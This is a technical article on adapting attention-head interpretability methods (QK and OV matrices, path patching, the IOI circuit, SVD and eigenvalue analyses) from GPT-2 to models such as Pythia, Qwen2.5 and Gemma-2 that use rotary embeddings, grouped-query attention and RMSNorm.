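# Moving attention-head interpretability from GPT-2 to models with rotary embeddings, grouped-query attention and RMSNorm

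## What does a head-level analysis of GPT-2 take for granted?

A transformer language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. It computes these scores through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained model's weights and internal values, what algorithm these parts carry out. Attention heads have been a good place to start because a short description, such as "attends to the previous token" or "copies names", often fits a single head, and experiments can test it.

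Much of head-level analysis was developed on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. Newer open models such as Google's Gemma-2, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are also transformers, and code written for GPT-2 will often run on them and return plausible numbers. But those numbers may not mean the same thing as in GPT-2, because the newer models encode position differently, share weights between several heads, and rescale their internal vectors differently.

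### The residual stream and a head's two matrices

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, supplied the bookkeeping that nearly all later work on heads uses. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads it through a linear map and adds its own output back, so that, leaving the MLP aside, layer $\ell$ does this:

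$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + \sum_h h(x^{\ell})$$

Textbooks usually describe a layer as stacking its heads' results into one long vector, then multiplying that vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, which turns the product into the sum above. Each head then has its own output, which one can measure or remove without changing those of the other heads in the layer.

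A head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs, but they only ever act in pairs. The query and key weights combine into the QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, which scores how strongly the token at position $i$ attends to the token at position $j$:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

A softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one (implementations first divide the scores by a constant). The value and output weights combine into the OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which fixes what the head copies and where in the residual stream it puts it:

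$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

In GPT-2 small, the QK and OV matrices are both 768-by-768 with rank at most 64, because each head has only 64 dimensions. The split is useful because the QK matrix determines where the head attends, while the OV matrix determines what it writes to the residual stream from those positions. With the attention weights held fixed at values recorded in an earlier run, the head's output is linear in its input.

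Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer toy models, show what this makes possible. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so after "Harry Potter ... Harry" it raises the logit of "Potter". It relies on a head in the layer below, which writes the identity of the preceding token at each position. The induction head's QK matrix then matches the current token against that information. One can read the whole mechanism off the products of weight matrices and confirm it on repeated strings of random tokens.

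### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied these tools to GPT-2 small on a grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Over 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy at roughly 80%. The two figures may be compatible, because the first counts every prompt on which "Mary" gets a higher logit than "John", and a stricter rule, such as requiring "Mary" to have the highest logit in the whole vocabulary, would give a lower number. A report of an IOI score for Gemma-2 therefore needs to state which rule it used.

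Direct logit attribution requires the least computation of the ways to look for the heads responsible, since one forward pass gives a number for all 144 heads. The final residual stream is a sum, so each logit is a sum too, apart from the last normalization. A head's direct contribution to the logit difference is the dot product of the vector it adds at the last position and the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John".

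That number shows what a head writes, and says little about why it wrote it. Patching goes after causes. In activation patching one runs the model on a second prompt, saves an internal value, inserts it into a run on the original prompt and lets everything downstream recompute. If the logit difference collapses, the value mattered, though perhaps only through some later head. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, closes off those detours:

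1. Run the model on the original prompt and on one with three unrelated names, and save all activations.
2. Rerun the original with the head under test set to its value from the second prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. MLPs and normalizations recompute.
3. Save what the chosen receiver (a later head's queries, keys or values, or the final residual stream) would have received.
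4. Run the original once more, changing only the receiver.

Wang and colleagues in fact found their heads this way, working backwards from the logits, and used the projection onto the unembedding as a follow-up. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. (In the usual notation 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.)

| Role | Heads | What they do on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
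| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and mark the repeat by that route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend from the last position to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy it |
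| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend like name movers but lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are gone |

Attention patterns and weights then showed what each class of head does. The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, and the more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in its direction (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads copy names in general by passing the residual stream at a name through each head's OV matrix and on to the logits, as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

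Knocking out all three name mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly compensated. A head's importance in the intact model is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing it, and in GPT-2 at least, a small ablation effect does not show that a head is uninvolved.

Some of this structure is visible in the weights without a prompt. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measured how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those a later head reads from. One of the strongest output-to-query links ran from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6, as the patching experiments would predict. They also disagreed with Wang and colleagues about a label, because in their replication head 0.5 scored higher as a duplicate-token head than head 0.10, which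 Wang and colleagues had themselves called "fuzzy".

The circuit is a good but incomplete account of the model's behavior. Run by itself, with everything else replaced by average activations, it recovers 87% of the logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, which has the same design but more layers, some of the heads with a direct effect on the logits did not attend to the two names. A difference between GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B may therefore have nothing to do with architecture.

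### What the steps assume

Each step of that pipeline works only if certain things are true of the model. Several of these are facts about GPT-2 that nobody had much reason to state at the time.

**One fixed QK matrix per head.** The score formula above depends on positions $i$ and $j$ only through the contents of $x_i$ and $x_j$, so applying $W_{QK}$ once to the whole vocabulary shows which tokens match which. Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 all use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so the effective matrix changes with the distance between the two tokens. Elhage and colleagues mentioned the "distorted QK matrices" of rotary models in a technical note, but their own toy models did not have this problem.

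GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding at the input, so the residual stream carries position information that heads can read, copy and move like any other content. Elhage and colleagues' toy models instead added position information only when computing queries and keys, which kept it out of the stream. Their paper notes that position vectors in the stream make possible a second induction algorithm, based on arithmetic with token positions.

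The IOI circuit leans on position heavily. Wang and colleagues separated two signals in what the S-inhibition heads write: which name occurred twice, and where its first occurrence stood. They patched in outputs from prompts that reversed one signal or the other. Reversing the name signal cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal took it to −0.99, which means that the model now preferred the wrong name. A simple sum fits all six of their conditions with a mean error of 7%:

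$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here each $S$ is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. Lengthening the start of the sentence made almost no difference (3.56 before, 3.57 after), so the signal seems to encode the distance between the two mentions rather than an absolute position. How the heads compute it remains open. Wang and colleagues list, as a check they did not run, testing whether the duplicate-token heads' OV matrices copy position vectors. That test can't be applied to a rotary model, because the input contains no position vectors. Such a model could still send a position signal, but it would have to build one from something else.

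A head-level analysis of GPT-2 assumes that **each head has its own keys and values**, so path patching can change the values of head 7.9 alone. Wang and colleagues relied on this when they traced the S-inhibition heads back through their values and, separately, their keys. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, several query heads share the same keys and values, so patching those keys or values affects all of these heads.

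**Head outputs add linearly.** Direct logit attribution relies on each head's output being added to the residual stream unchanged. Gemma-2 normalizes the summed output of an attention layer before adding it, so each head's contribution depends on the outputs of the other heads in that layer.

**LayerNorm can mostly be folded into the weights.** Before each GPT-2 layer reads the residual stream, LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by learned gains and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues showed that subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map and that the gains and bias can merge into the next weight matrix. Only the division remains, which rescales the whole vector at each position by a single number. Because LayerNorm discards the mean, analysts often also centre the weights that write to the residual stream, which leaves GPT-2's output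 unchanged. RMSNorm, which Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 use, keeps the mean, so the same edit alters the model.

The leftover division complicates the analysis even in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their dot products with the unembedding omit the final layer's scaling. They tried approximating it, but the approximations were complicated and produced similar plots. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that simplifying the weights beforehand substantially changes the older composition score, a standard measure of how strongly two heads connect. Weight-based measures are therefore comparable between two models only if the preprocessing is the same, or at least equally valid, in both.

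A smaller issue is that $W_{QK}$ alone omits the query bias, which adds an amount to each attended token's score that depends on that token but not on the current one. A key bias has no effect in GPT-2 because it adds the same amount to every score in a row, and the softmax cancels it. Under RoPE, the rotation makes that amount vary with distance, so the softmax no longer cancels it.

### Four models side by side

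| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers; residual width | 12; 768 | 12; 768 | 28; 3584 | 26; 2304 |
| Position encoding | Learned vector added to the embedding | RoPE on part of each query and key | RoPE | RoPE |
| Query heads / KV heads | 12 / 12 | 12 / 12 | 28 / 4 | 8 / 4 |
| Head size | 64 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Normalization | LayerNorm before each sub-layer | LayerNorm before each sub-layer | RMSNorm before each sub-layer | RMSNorm before and after each sub-layer |
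| Attention biases | Queries, keys, values, output | Queries, keys, values, output | Queries, keys, values | None |
| Soft-caps | None | None | None | 50 on attention scores, 30 on output logits |
| Attention window | All earlier tokens | All earlier tokens | All earlier tokens | Alternates between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens |
| Attention and MLP | In sequence | In parallel | In sequence | In sequence |
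| Unembedding | Same weights as embedding | Separate | Separate | Same weights as embedding |

A KV head is one set of key and value weights. Grouped-query attention (GQA) uses fewer KV heads than query heads, while multi-head attention (MHA) uses equal numbers. The Gemma column comes from Google DeepMind's report *Gemma 2* (2024). Most of the Qwen column comes from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), with the width and head size from *Reviser* (2026). *Pythia* (2023) describes the rotary embeddings, parallel layout and separate unembedding of the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI built for interpretability work. Where the papers don't mention biases, the parameter names in the released weights show whether the model has them.

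Two entries in the Gemma column can cause bugs. Code often computes the head size as width divided by number of heads. *Reviser* uses this formula for Qwen2.5, where it is correct, but for Gemma-2-2B it gives 288 instead of the true value, 256. The Gemma report also lists "num_groups = 2", which here means two query heads per KV head. Gemma-2-2B has four such groups. The 4,096-token attention window has no effect on IOI because the prompts are only a couple of dozen tokens long.

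Of the four models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M offer the closest comparison to a test of RoPE. They have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, each head has its own keys and values, and both models use LayerNorm. They differ mainly in position encoding, but also in training data, tokenizer and layer structure. Pythia's MLP runs in parallel with the attention layer instead of after it, so a head's output never passes through the MLP of its own layer, and a path-patching script that assumes it does will trace a path that doesn't exist. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found a similar IOI algorithm in Pythia models of various sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. Their result is evidence about partial RoPE and parallel layers, but not about shared keys or RMSNorm.

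Qwen2.5 differs from Pythia in nearly everything the table lists. It uses GQA instead of MHA, RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, sequential instead of parallel layers, and full instead of partial RoPE. Comparing the two can therefore show that a result doesn't depend on Pythia's particular design, but if a result fails to carry over, the comparison can't show which change was responsible. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026), which concerns how much numerical precision to give each block of a compressed model, found that its method's advantage on Pythia also appeared on Qwen2.5, so the peculiarities of Pythia's design had not produced it. However, Qwen2.5-3B needed separate treatment because a single block dominated it, even though it has the same design as the other Qwen2.5 models.

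Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 both use RoPE, GQA and an RMSNorm before each sub-layer. Comparing them can show the combined effect of Gemma's second normalization, soft-caps and alternating window, but other differences could also affect the result. The models differ in their bias terms, and Qwen2.5 has five to eight query heads per KV head, depending on model size, while Gemma-2 has two. Google also trained Gemma-2-2B to imitate a larger model's predictions, which architecture tables don't show. The comparison people most want to make, between GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, confounds all these differences with the change to RoPE, GQA and RMSNorm.

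No pair in the table isolates the effect of GQA. The Gemma team did train such a pair, one version of the 9B model with MHA and one with GQA, and *Gemma 2* reports their averages over four benchmarks as 50.3 and 50.8 respectively. These similar scores don't show whether the heads do the same jobs in both versions. The best public substitute may be comparing Alibaba's original Qwen with Qwen2. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the newer models replaced MHA with GQA and kept the rotary embeddings, the query, key and value biases, and RMSNorm. They also added a scheme for splitting long inputs into chunks, which changes nothing when the input fits into one chunk. The training data changed too, but on a short IOI prompt, a difference between Qwen and Qwen2 would have far fewer possible causes than one between GPT-2 and Gemma.

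## How do rotary embeddings change the study of where a head attends?

Su and colleagues proposed rotary position embedding (RoPE) in 2021, and Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 use it in place of GPT-2's position vectors. EleutherAI's *rotary embeddings* points out that some earlier schemes needed a full table of position biases for every pair of tokens, which many more efficient variants of attention never build. RoPE was appealing partly because it avoids this table by rotating the queries and keys. But with this rotation, a head's weights no longer give a single QK matrix.

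### One QK matrix per offset

Take a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at position $i$ and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at position $j$, where $x$ is the normalized vector the layer reads. (Some newer models also normalize the queries and keys themselves, which this derivation leaves out.) RoPE multiplies each by a rotation matrix $R$ raised to the power of the token's position, and the attention score is the dot product of the results:

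$$s_{ij} = (R^i W_Q x_i)^\top (R^j W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top (R^i)^\top R^j\, W_K x_j$$

Transposing a rotation reverses it, so $(R^i)^\top = R^{-i}$ and the two rotations merge into one:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top R^{\,j-i}\, W_K\, x_j$$

Apart from what the token vectors themselves contain, position now enters only through the difference between $i$ and $j$. Writing $\Delta = i - j$ for the offset, the distance from the attending token back to the attended one, the head's QK matrix is

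$$W_{QK}^{(\Delta)} = W_Q^\top R^{-\Delta}\, W_K$$

With rotary embeddings, a head has a separate query-key matrix for each offset between the query and key positions, from 0 to the end of the context window. Analysis code written for GPT-2 computes $W_Q^\top W_K$, which is the matrix for offset 0 and describes a token attending to itself.

The sign of the exponent depends on notation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) multiplies token vectors from the left and gives the same score as $x_d^\top W_Q R^{(d-s)} W_K^\top x_s$, where $d$ is the attending position and $s$ the attended one. Both versions are correct, but using the exponent from one in code written for the other gives the matrix for a key $\Delta$ tokens after the query, which the model never uses.

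### Splitting the score into frequency pairs

$R$ divides the head's dimensions into pairs and rotates each pair in its own plane, at its own speed. *AdaRoPE* (2026) gives the usual schedule as $\theta_f = b^{-2f/d}$ radians per token for pair $f$, where $d$ is the head size and the base $b$ is typically 10,000. With that base, speeds range from 1 radian per token down to about 0.0001. Gemma-2-2B has a head size of 256, so each head has 128 pairs, half of which rotate by 0.01 radians per token or less.

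Because the pairs never mix, the score is a sum over them, as Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, write out. If $\varphi_f$ is the angle from the query to the key in plane $f$ before any rotation, then

$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \lVert q_i^{(f)}\rVert\, \lVert k_j^{(f)}\rVert \cos(\varphi_f - \theta_f \Delta)$$

The simplest case is a single pair with $q = k = (1,0)$, so that $\varphi = 0$ and the score is just $\cos(\theta\Delta)$:

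| Offset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 radian per token | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | −0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 radian per token | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.540 |

The fast pair goes from a perfect match at offset 0 to an almost perfect mismatch at offset 3. The slow pair hardly changes over ten tokens, but it will also reach a mismatch if the text is long enough.

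Now set $k = (0,1)$ instead. The offset-0 score is zero, so $W_Q^\top W_K$ shows no interaction, yet in the fast pair the score is 0.84 at offset 1 and 0.91 at offset 2. The general reason becomes visible when one expands the rotation. With $J$ for a quarter turn, and $W_Q^{(f)}$ and $W_K^{(f)}$ for the two rows of each weight matrix that belong to pair $f$,

$$W_{QK}^{(\Delta)} = \sum_f \cos(\theta_f\Delta)\; W_Q^{(f)\top} W_K^{(f)} \;-\; \sin(\theta_f\Delta)\; W_Q^{(f)\top} J\, W_K^{(f)}$$

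At offset 0 every sine is zero, so the second set of matrices drops out. An analyst who looks only at $W_Q^\top W_K$ misses that second set, which is half of what determines the head's scores at other offsets.

The same formula shows how a head can prefer a particular distance. If its keys sit one radian ahead of its queries in the fastest plane, that plane's score peaks at offset 1. The score at offset 7 is still 0.96 of the peak, because the plane has turned almost a full circle by then, so a clean previous-token pattern needs several planes rotating at different speeds. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance there is a key that makes attention peak at that distance. They also show that random queries and keys have an expected score of zero at every distance. These results undercut the common idea that RoPE simply makes scores fade as tokens get further apart,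 and also the assumption that short offsets are representative of all offsets.

*contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2* splits the exponentiated attention score in GPT-2's first layer into a factor that depends only on the attended token's position and one that depends only on its content. A rotary score generally has no such split, because the rotation acts on the content. The exception is a model with biases on both queries and keys, such as Pythia or Qwen2.5. Multiplying out the biased score produces the term $b_Q^\top R^{\,j-i}\, b_K$, which depends only on the offset between the two tokens. Gemma-2 has no biases, so it would need something like a direction shared by all its token vectors to get the same effect.

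### Which measurements break

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a QK matrix as a sum of terms $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, each of which pairs a query-side direction with a key-side direction. An analyst can then describe a head as attending from tokens that contain $u_1$ to tokens that contain $v_1$. Under RoPE, this description must specify the offset between the two tokens. RoPE's rotation is invertible, so the queries and keys each read the same full set of directions at every offset, but the offset changes which query direction pairs with which key direction, and how strongly. RoPE is not the only obstacle to this method. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026), which studies the complex eigenvalues of QK matrices, cites an earlier report by Millidge and Black that SVD gave interpretable directions for other weight matrices but failed on QK.

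With rotary embeddings, the result of an eigenvalue test can reverse depending on the offset between tokens. A positive eigenvalue of a QK matrix means that tokens containing some direction attend to other tokens containing it. Suppose a head has one pair of dimensions that rotates by 1 radian per token, and its query and key weights are both the identity. At offset 0, both eigenvalues are 1, which looks like perfect matching between similar tokens. At offset 1 they are $0.54 \pm 0.84i$, and at offset 3 they are $-0.99 \pm 0.14i$, which looks like avoidance. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* also describes a study by Jamil and Kapadia, who found an eigenvalue with a positive real part in all 1,776 heads they tested from five models, though for a rotary model such a finding describes only one offset.

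The same problem affects composition scores between two heads whenever the later head's QK matrix appears in them. The score for an earlier head's effect on a later head's queries or keys is the norm of the product of the two heads' matrices, divided by the norms of both matrices. The norms of the product and the QK matrix both change with offset. In the standard induction mechanism, where a previous-token head feeds an induction head's keys, the relevant offset runs from the current token back to the token after its earlier occurrence, so it can take almost any value.

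Yamagiwa and colleagues offer a way around this, although they had a different aim. Their overlap measure, the projection kernel, ignores the sizes of the weights and depends only on the subspaces that the two heads write to and read from. Rotation inside the head changes neither subspace, so the measure is the same at every offset. They report that it also works for comparing labelled IOI heads in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which uses RoPE. However, it doesn't show at which offsets a connection would matter, and raw values can't be compared between models because the overlap expected by chance differs. For two random head subspaces, it is about 5.3 in GPT-2 small and about 28 in Gemma-2-2B, which has larger heads.

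RoPE does not rotate the values, so it leaves the OV matrix unchanged. Once the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are known, a head's output is still $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$. Wang and colleagues' copying test for name movers, which passes the residual stream at a name through the OV matrix, therefore needs no correction for the rotation, and neither do tests of composition through values. If such a test gives an odd result in Gemma-2, the cause is something other than the rotation, perhaps the shared values or the extra normalization.

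### Choosing an offset, averaging, or splitting by frequency

For a particular prompt, the offset between the two tokens is known, and $W_{QK}^{(\Delta)}$ at that offset is exact. For a previous-token head, offset 1 is the obvious choice. A description that covers many prompts is harder to produce.

Many analyses default to offset 0. *SVD-Attention* (2026), which compresses attention in Llama-2-7B, does this and calls it a "practical post-hoc approximation". It also gives a bound, valid at every position, on the error from dropping the smaller singular directions. The bound is reassuring for compression, which aims to change the output as little as possible, but it doesn't show that the directions with the largest singular values at offset 0 account for the head's attention at offset 40.

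There is some evidence that offset 0 can be good enough. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) includes a small experiment with a context of 16 tokens and five rotary pairs, whose periods ranged from about 6 to 251 tokens. The singular vectors of the offset-0 matrix lined up closely with the features that mattered, because training had put the features that don't depend on position into the three slowest pairs. Even the fastest of those three completes less than half a turn in 16 tokens. Over a context of thousands of tokens, far fewer pairs rotate so little.

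On an IOI prompt of about 20 tokens, the slower half of Gemma-2-2B's pairs rotate by at most 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees. The offset-0 matrix may therefore be a fair guide to a head that relies on these pairs to find names by their content, but it would be a poor guide to a head that tracks position.

Averaging the matrices over many offsets, instead of picking one, biases the result toward pairs that rotate slowly. Over the first 100 offsets, the average shrinks a pair that turns at 1 radian per token to less than 1% of its strength, but leaves one that turns at 0.01 radian per token with 96%. The average therefore keeps the slow, mostly content-based part of the head, and a previous-token head built from fast pairs would nearly vanish. Weighting the average by how often the head attends at each offset in real text would help, but requires running the model.

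Splitting a head's attention score by frequency loses no information. Each pair of dimensions contributes two fixed matrices of rank at most two, the cosine and sine terms above, and these describe the head at every offset. Gemma-2-2B needs 256 such matrices per query head, which is a lot to examine. Barbero and colleagues summarize them by averaging the lengths of the queries and keys within each pair over some text, because the product of the two lengths limits how much the pair can add to a score. In Gemma 7B, whose heads also have 128 pairs, the slowly rotating pairs had most of the length. Length doesn't capture the angle between query and key, so it shows which pairs could matter but not what they match.

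Keeping the pairs intact also matters because RoPE restricts the choice of coordinates inside a head. In GPT-2 these coordinates are arbitrary, because one can mix the rows of $W_Q$ in any invertible way, undo the mixing in $W_K$, and get the same QK matrix. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) shows that under RoPE the only such changes that preserve the matrix at all offsets are a rotation and a rescaling within each pair. For a head of size 256, this leaves 256 free parameters instead of 65,536. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module of TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, describes an experimental option, off by default, that rebuilds $W_Q$ and $W_K$ from the SVD of their product. This is harmless in GPT-2, but on a rotary model it would mix pairs that rotate at different speeds and make the scores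 wrong at every offset except 0.

### Moving the rotation into the token vectors

Franco and colleagues take another approach in ACC++, which traces which earlier components cause a head to attend where it does. The method relies on the SVD of each head's QK matrix. Its predecessor, ACC, used a different matrix for each offset, while ACC++ keeps $W_Q^\top W_K$ and changes the token vectors instead.

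The trick is to ask what vector, given to an unrotated head, would produce the rotated query. One computes the query, rotates it, and maps it back to the residual stream with the pseudo-inverse $W_Q^{+}$. The same steps apply on the key side:

$$\tilde{x}_i = W_Q^{+} R^i\, W_Q\, x_i \qquad\qquad \tilde{y}_j = W_K^{+} R^j\, W_K\, x_j$$

Multiplying $\tilde{x}_i$ by $W_Q$ gives $R^i W_Q x_i$, because $W_Q W_Q^{+}$ is the identity. So $\tilde{x}_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, \tilde{y}_j$ equals the true rotary score. The same method handles biases by adding a fixed vector to the token vector before rotating, $W_Q^{+} b_Q$ for queries and $W_K^{+} b_K$ for keys.

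The identity holds only if $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have full rank, meaning that none of the head's dimensions is redundant. In practice they also need to be well-conditioned, because the pseudo-inverse magnifies rounding errors when the largest singular value is far larger than the smallest. Franco and colleagues report that the ratio of the two, the condition number, is below 1,000 for every query and key matrix in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and usually much lower. Ratios in this range are safe in 32-bit arithmetic but less so in bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which many models are released, because it keeps only two or three significant digits. It therefore makes sense to convert the weights to 32-bit before computing the pseudo-inverse.

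ACC++ therefore gets the correct scores with one SVD per head, but the residual-stream direction that corresponds to each singular direction now depends on the token's position. Projecting the transformed vector $\tilde{x}_i$ onto a direction $u_k$ is equivalent to projecting the original $x_i$ onto $W_Q^\top (R^i)^\top (W_Q^{+})^\top u_k$. In the one-pair example at 1 radian per token, with $W_Q$ equal to the identity, the singular direction $(1,0)$ corresponds to $(1,0)$ in the residual stream at position 0, to $(0.54, -0.84)$ at position 1, and to $(-0.99, -0.14)$, almost the opposite direction, at position 3.

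This can alter an attribution even when the head's behavior is unchanged. With the same pair, but with $W_K$ doubling the first coordinate, the two singular directions have different strengths. If a query and a key at the same position are both $(1,0)$ before rotation, their score is 1. At position 0, the first singular direction accounts for all of it. Adding one token in front of the text leaves the score at 1, but the first direction then accounts for 0.29 of it and the second for 0.71.

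How much this matters in a trained model depends on the pairs a head uses. Directions in a slow pair drift very little over a short prompt. Franco and colleagues found a short verbal description for 63% of the signals they traced on IOI in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. Drifting directions would lower the percentages for Pythia and Gemma, but so might the many other differences between these models. One could test this directly by putting a few neutral tokens before each prompt and checking whether the signals keep their descriptions, particularly in heads that attend at fixed distances. The original ACC approach, which computes one SVD for each offset, is slower but avoids the drift problem.

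### Partial rotation and the pairing of dimensions

Some models rotate only part of each query and key. *AdaRoPE* describes this as setting $\theta_f = 0$ for some of the pairs, and for interpretability it is good news. The QK matrix splits exactly into a part that is the same at every offset and a part that rotates:

$$W_{QK}^{(\Delta)} = W_{\text{fixed}} + W_{\text{rot}}^{(\Delta)}$$

The Pythia models' configuration files specify that only a quarter of each head's dimensions are rotated. In Pythia-160M, this leaves 48 of each head's 64 dimensions unrotated, and one can analyze their part of the QK matrix, $W_{\text{fixed}}$, much like GPT-2's QK matrix. Gemma-2 rotates every dimension, so a QK analysis that works on Pythia-160M because of those 48 dimensions might not work on Gemma-2.

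Gemma 4 returns to partial rotation in some layers. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (Poperszky, 2026), an independent report on running such models on CPUs, the model's sliding-window layers rotate all pairs with base 10,000, while its full-attention layers rotate only the first quarter, with base 1,000,000. Barbero and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme, p-RoPE, which leaves the slowest pairs unrotated so that they can carry content over any distance. It improved performance in their 2-billion-parameter models. In a Gemma 4 full-attention layer, with heads of size 512, 192 of the 256 pairs would belong to $W_{\text{fixed}}$. Code that applies one rotation to every layer would rotate the queries and keys in these layers incorrectly.

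Which dimensions form a pair depends on the convention. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) pairs neighbours, so dimension 1 goes with 2 and 3 with 4. Hugging Face's implementation, as Poperszky notes, pairs each dimension in the first half of the head with its counterpart in the second half, so in Gemma-2-2B dimension 1 goes with 129. The two conventions differ only in the order of the dimensions, and a model can use either as long as the code matches the weights.

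Code that pairs dimensions differently from the model still runs, but it can compute the wrong scores. For example, suppose a head of size 4 has two pairs that turn at 1 and 0.01 radian per token, and the query and key are both unit vectors along dimension 2. If neighbouring dimensions are paired, dimension 2 belongs to the fast pair and the score at offset 3 is −0.99. If the dimensions are paired across split halves, it belongs to the slow pair and the score is 1.00. Most sanity checks will miss the mistake, because the wrong pairing also preserves vector lengths, gives scores that depend only on the offset, and matches the right pairing at offset 0. Comparing recomputed scores with the model's own at several nonzero offsets exposes it. With partial rotation, only the rotated part is split into halves, so in Pythia-160M dimension 1 is paired with dimension 9, not dimension 33.

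### Feature tables and classifying heads from weights

One can also study which interpretable features a head connects, instead of working with raw directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few feature directions chosen from thousands. Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, covers every layer of Gemma-2-2B. An informal analysis of layer 13 used it to build QK and OV tables without running the model. The analysis applied the RMSNorm gains to the about 16,000 feature directions from the end of layer 12, then passed them through each head's query, key and value weights. The QK table lists the dot product of every feature's query with every feature's key. The OV table lists how strongly each feature, once a head copies it, activates each feature at the end of layer 13.

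The OV tables were easier to read than the QK tables. One entry for head 0 linked a feature for references to scientific research and studies to one for past participles and auxiliary verbs, which fits the way scientists write. The OV tables leave out the MLP, which acts between the head's output and the end of the layer, but they correctly contain no rotation. In the QK tables, the strongest entries often paired a feature with itself. Some entries come in groups of four, as in head 7, where a feature for legal terms and one for structured data each match themselves at about 0.32 and each other at about −0.32 to −0.33. A single query direction and a single key direction would produce nearly the same values, so the four entries may reflect one fact about the head.

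The QK tables leave out the rotation, so they describe attention only at offset 0, where a token attends to itself. This matters most for head 0. A separate calculation included the rotation and scored the SAE's bias vector, a stand-in for an average token, against itself at different distances. In that calculation, head 0 attended mostly to the previous token, and at that distance the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions have turned by one radian. The largest entry in head 0's QK table is only about 0.10, compared with 0.33 for head 7, and one interpretation was that head 0 gathers general context from many tokens. That interpretation should be checked against the same table at offset 1 before it is accepted.

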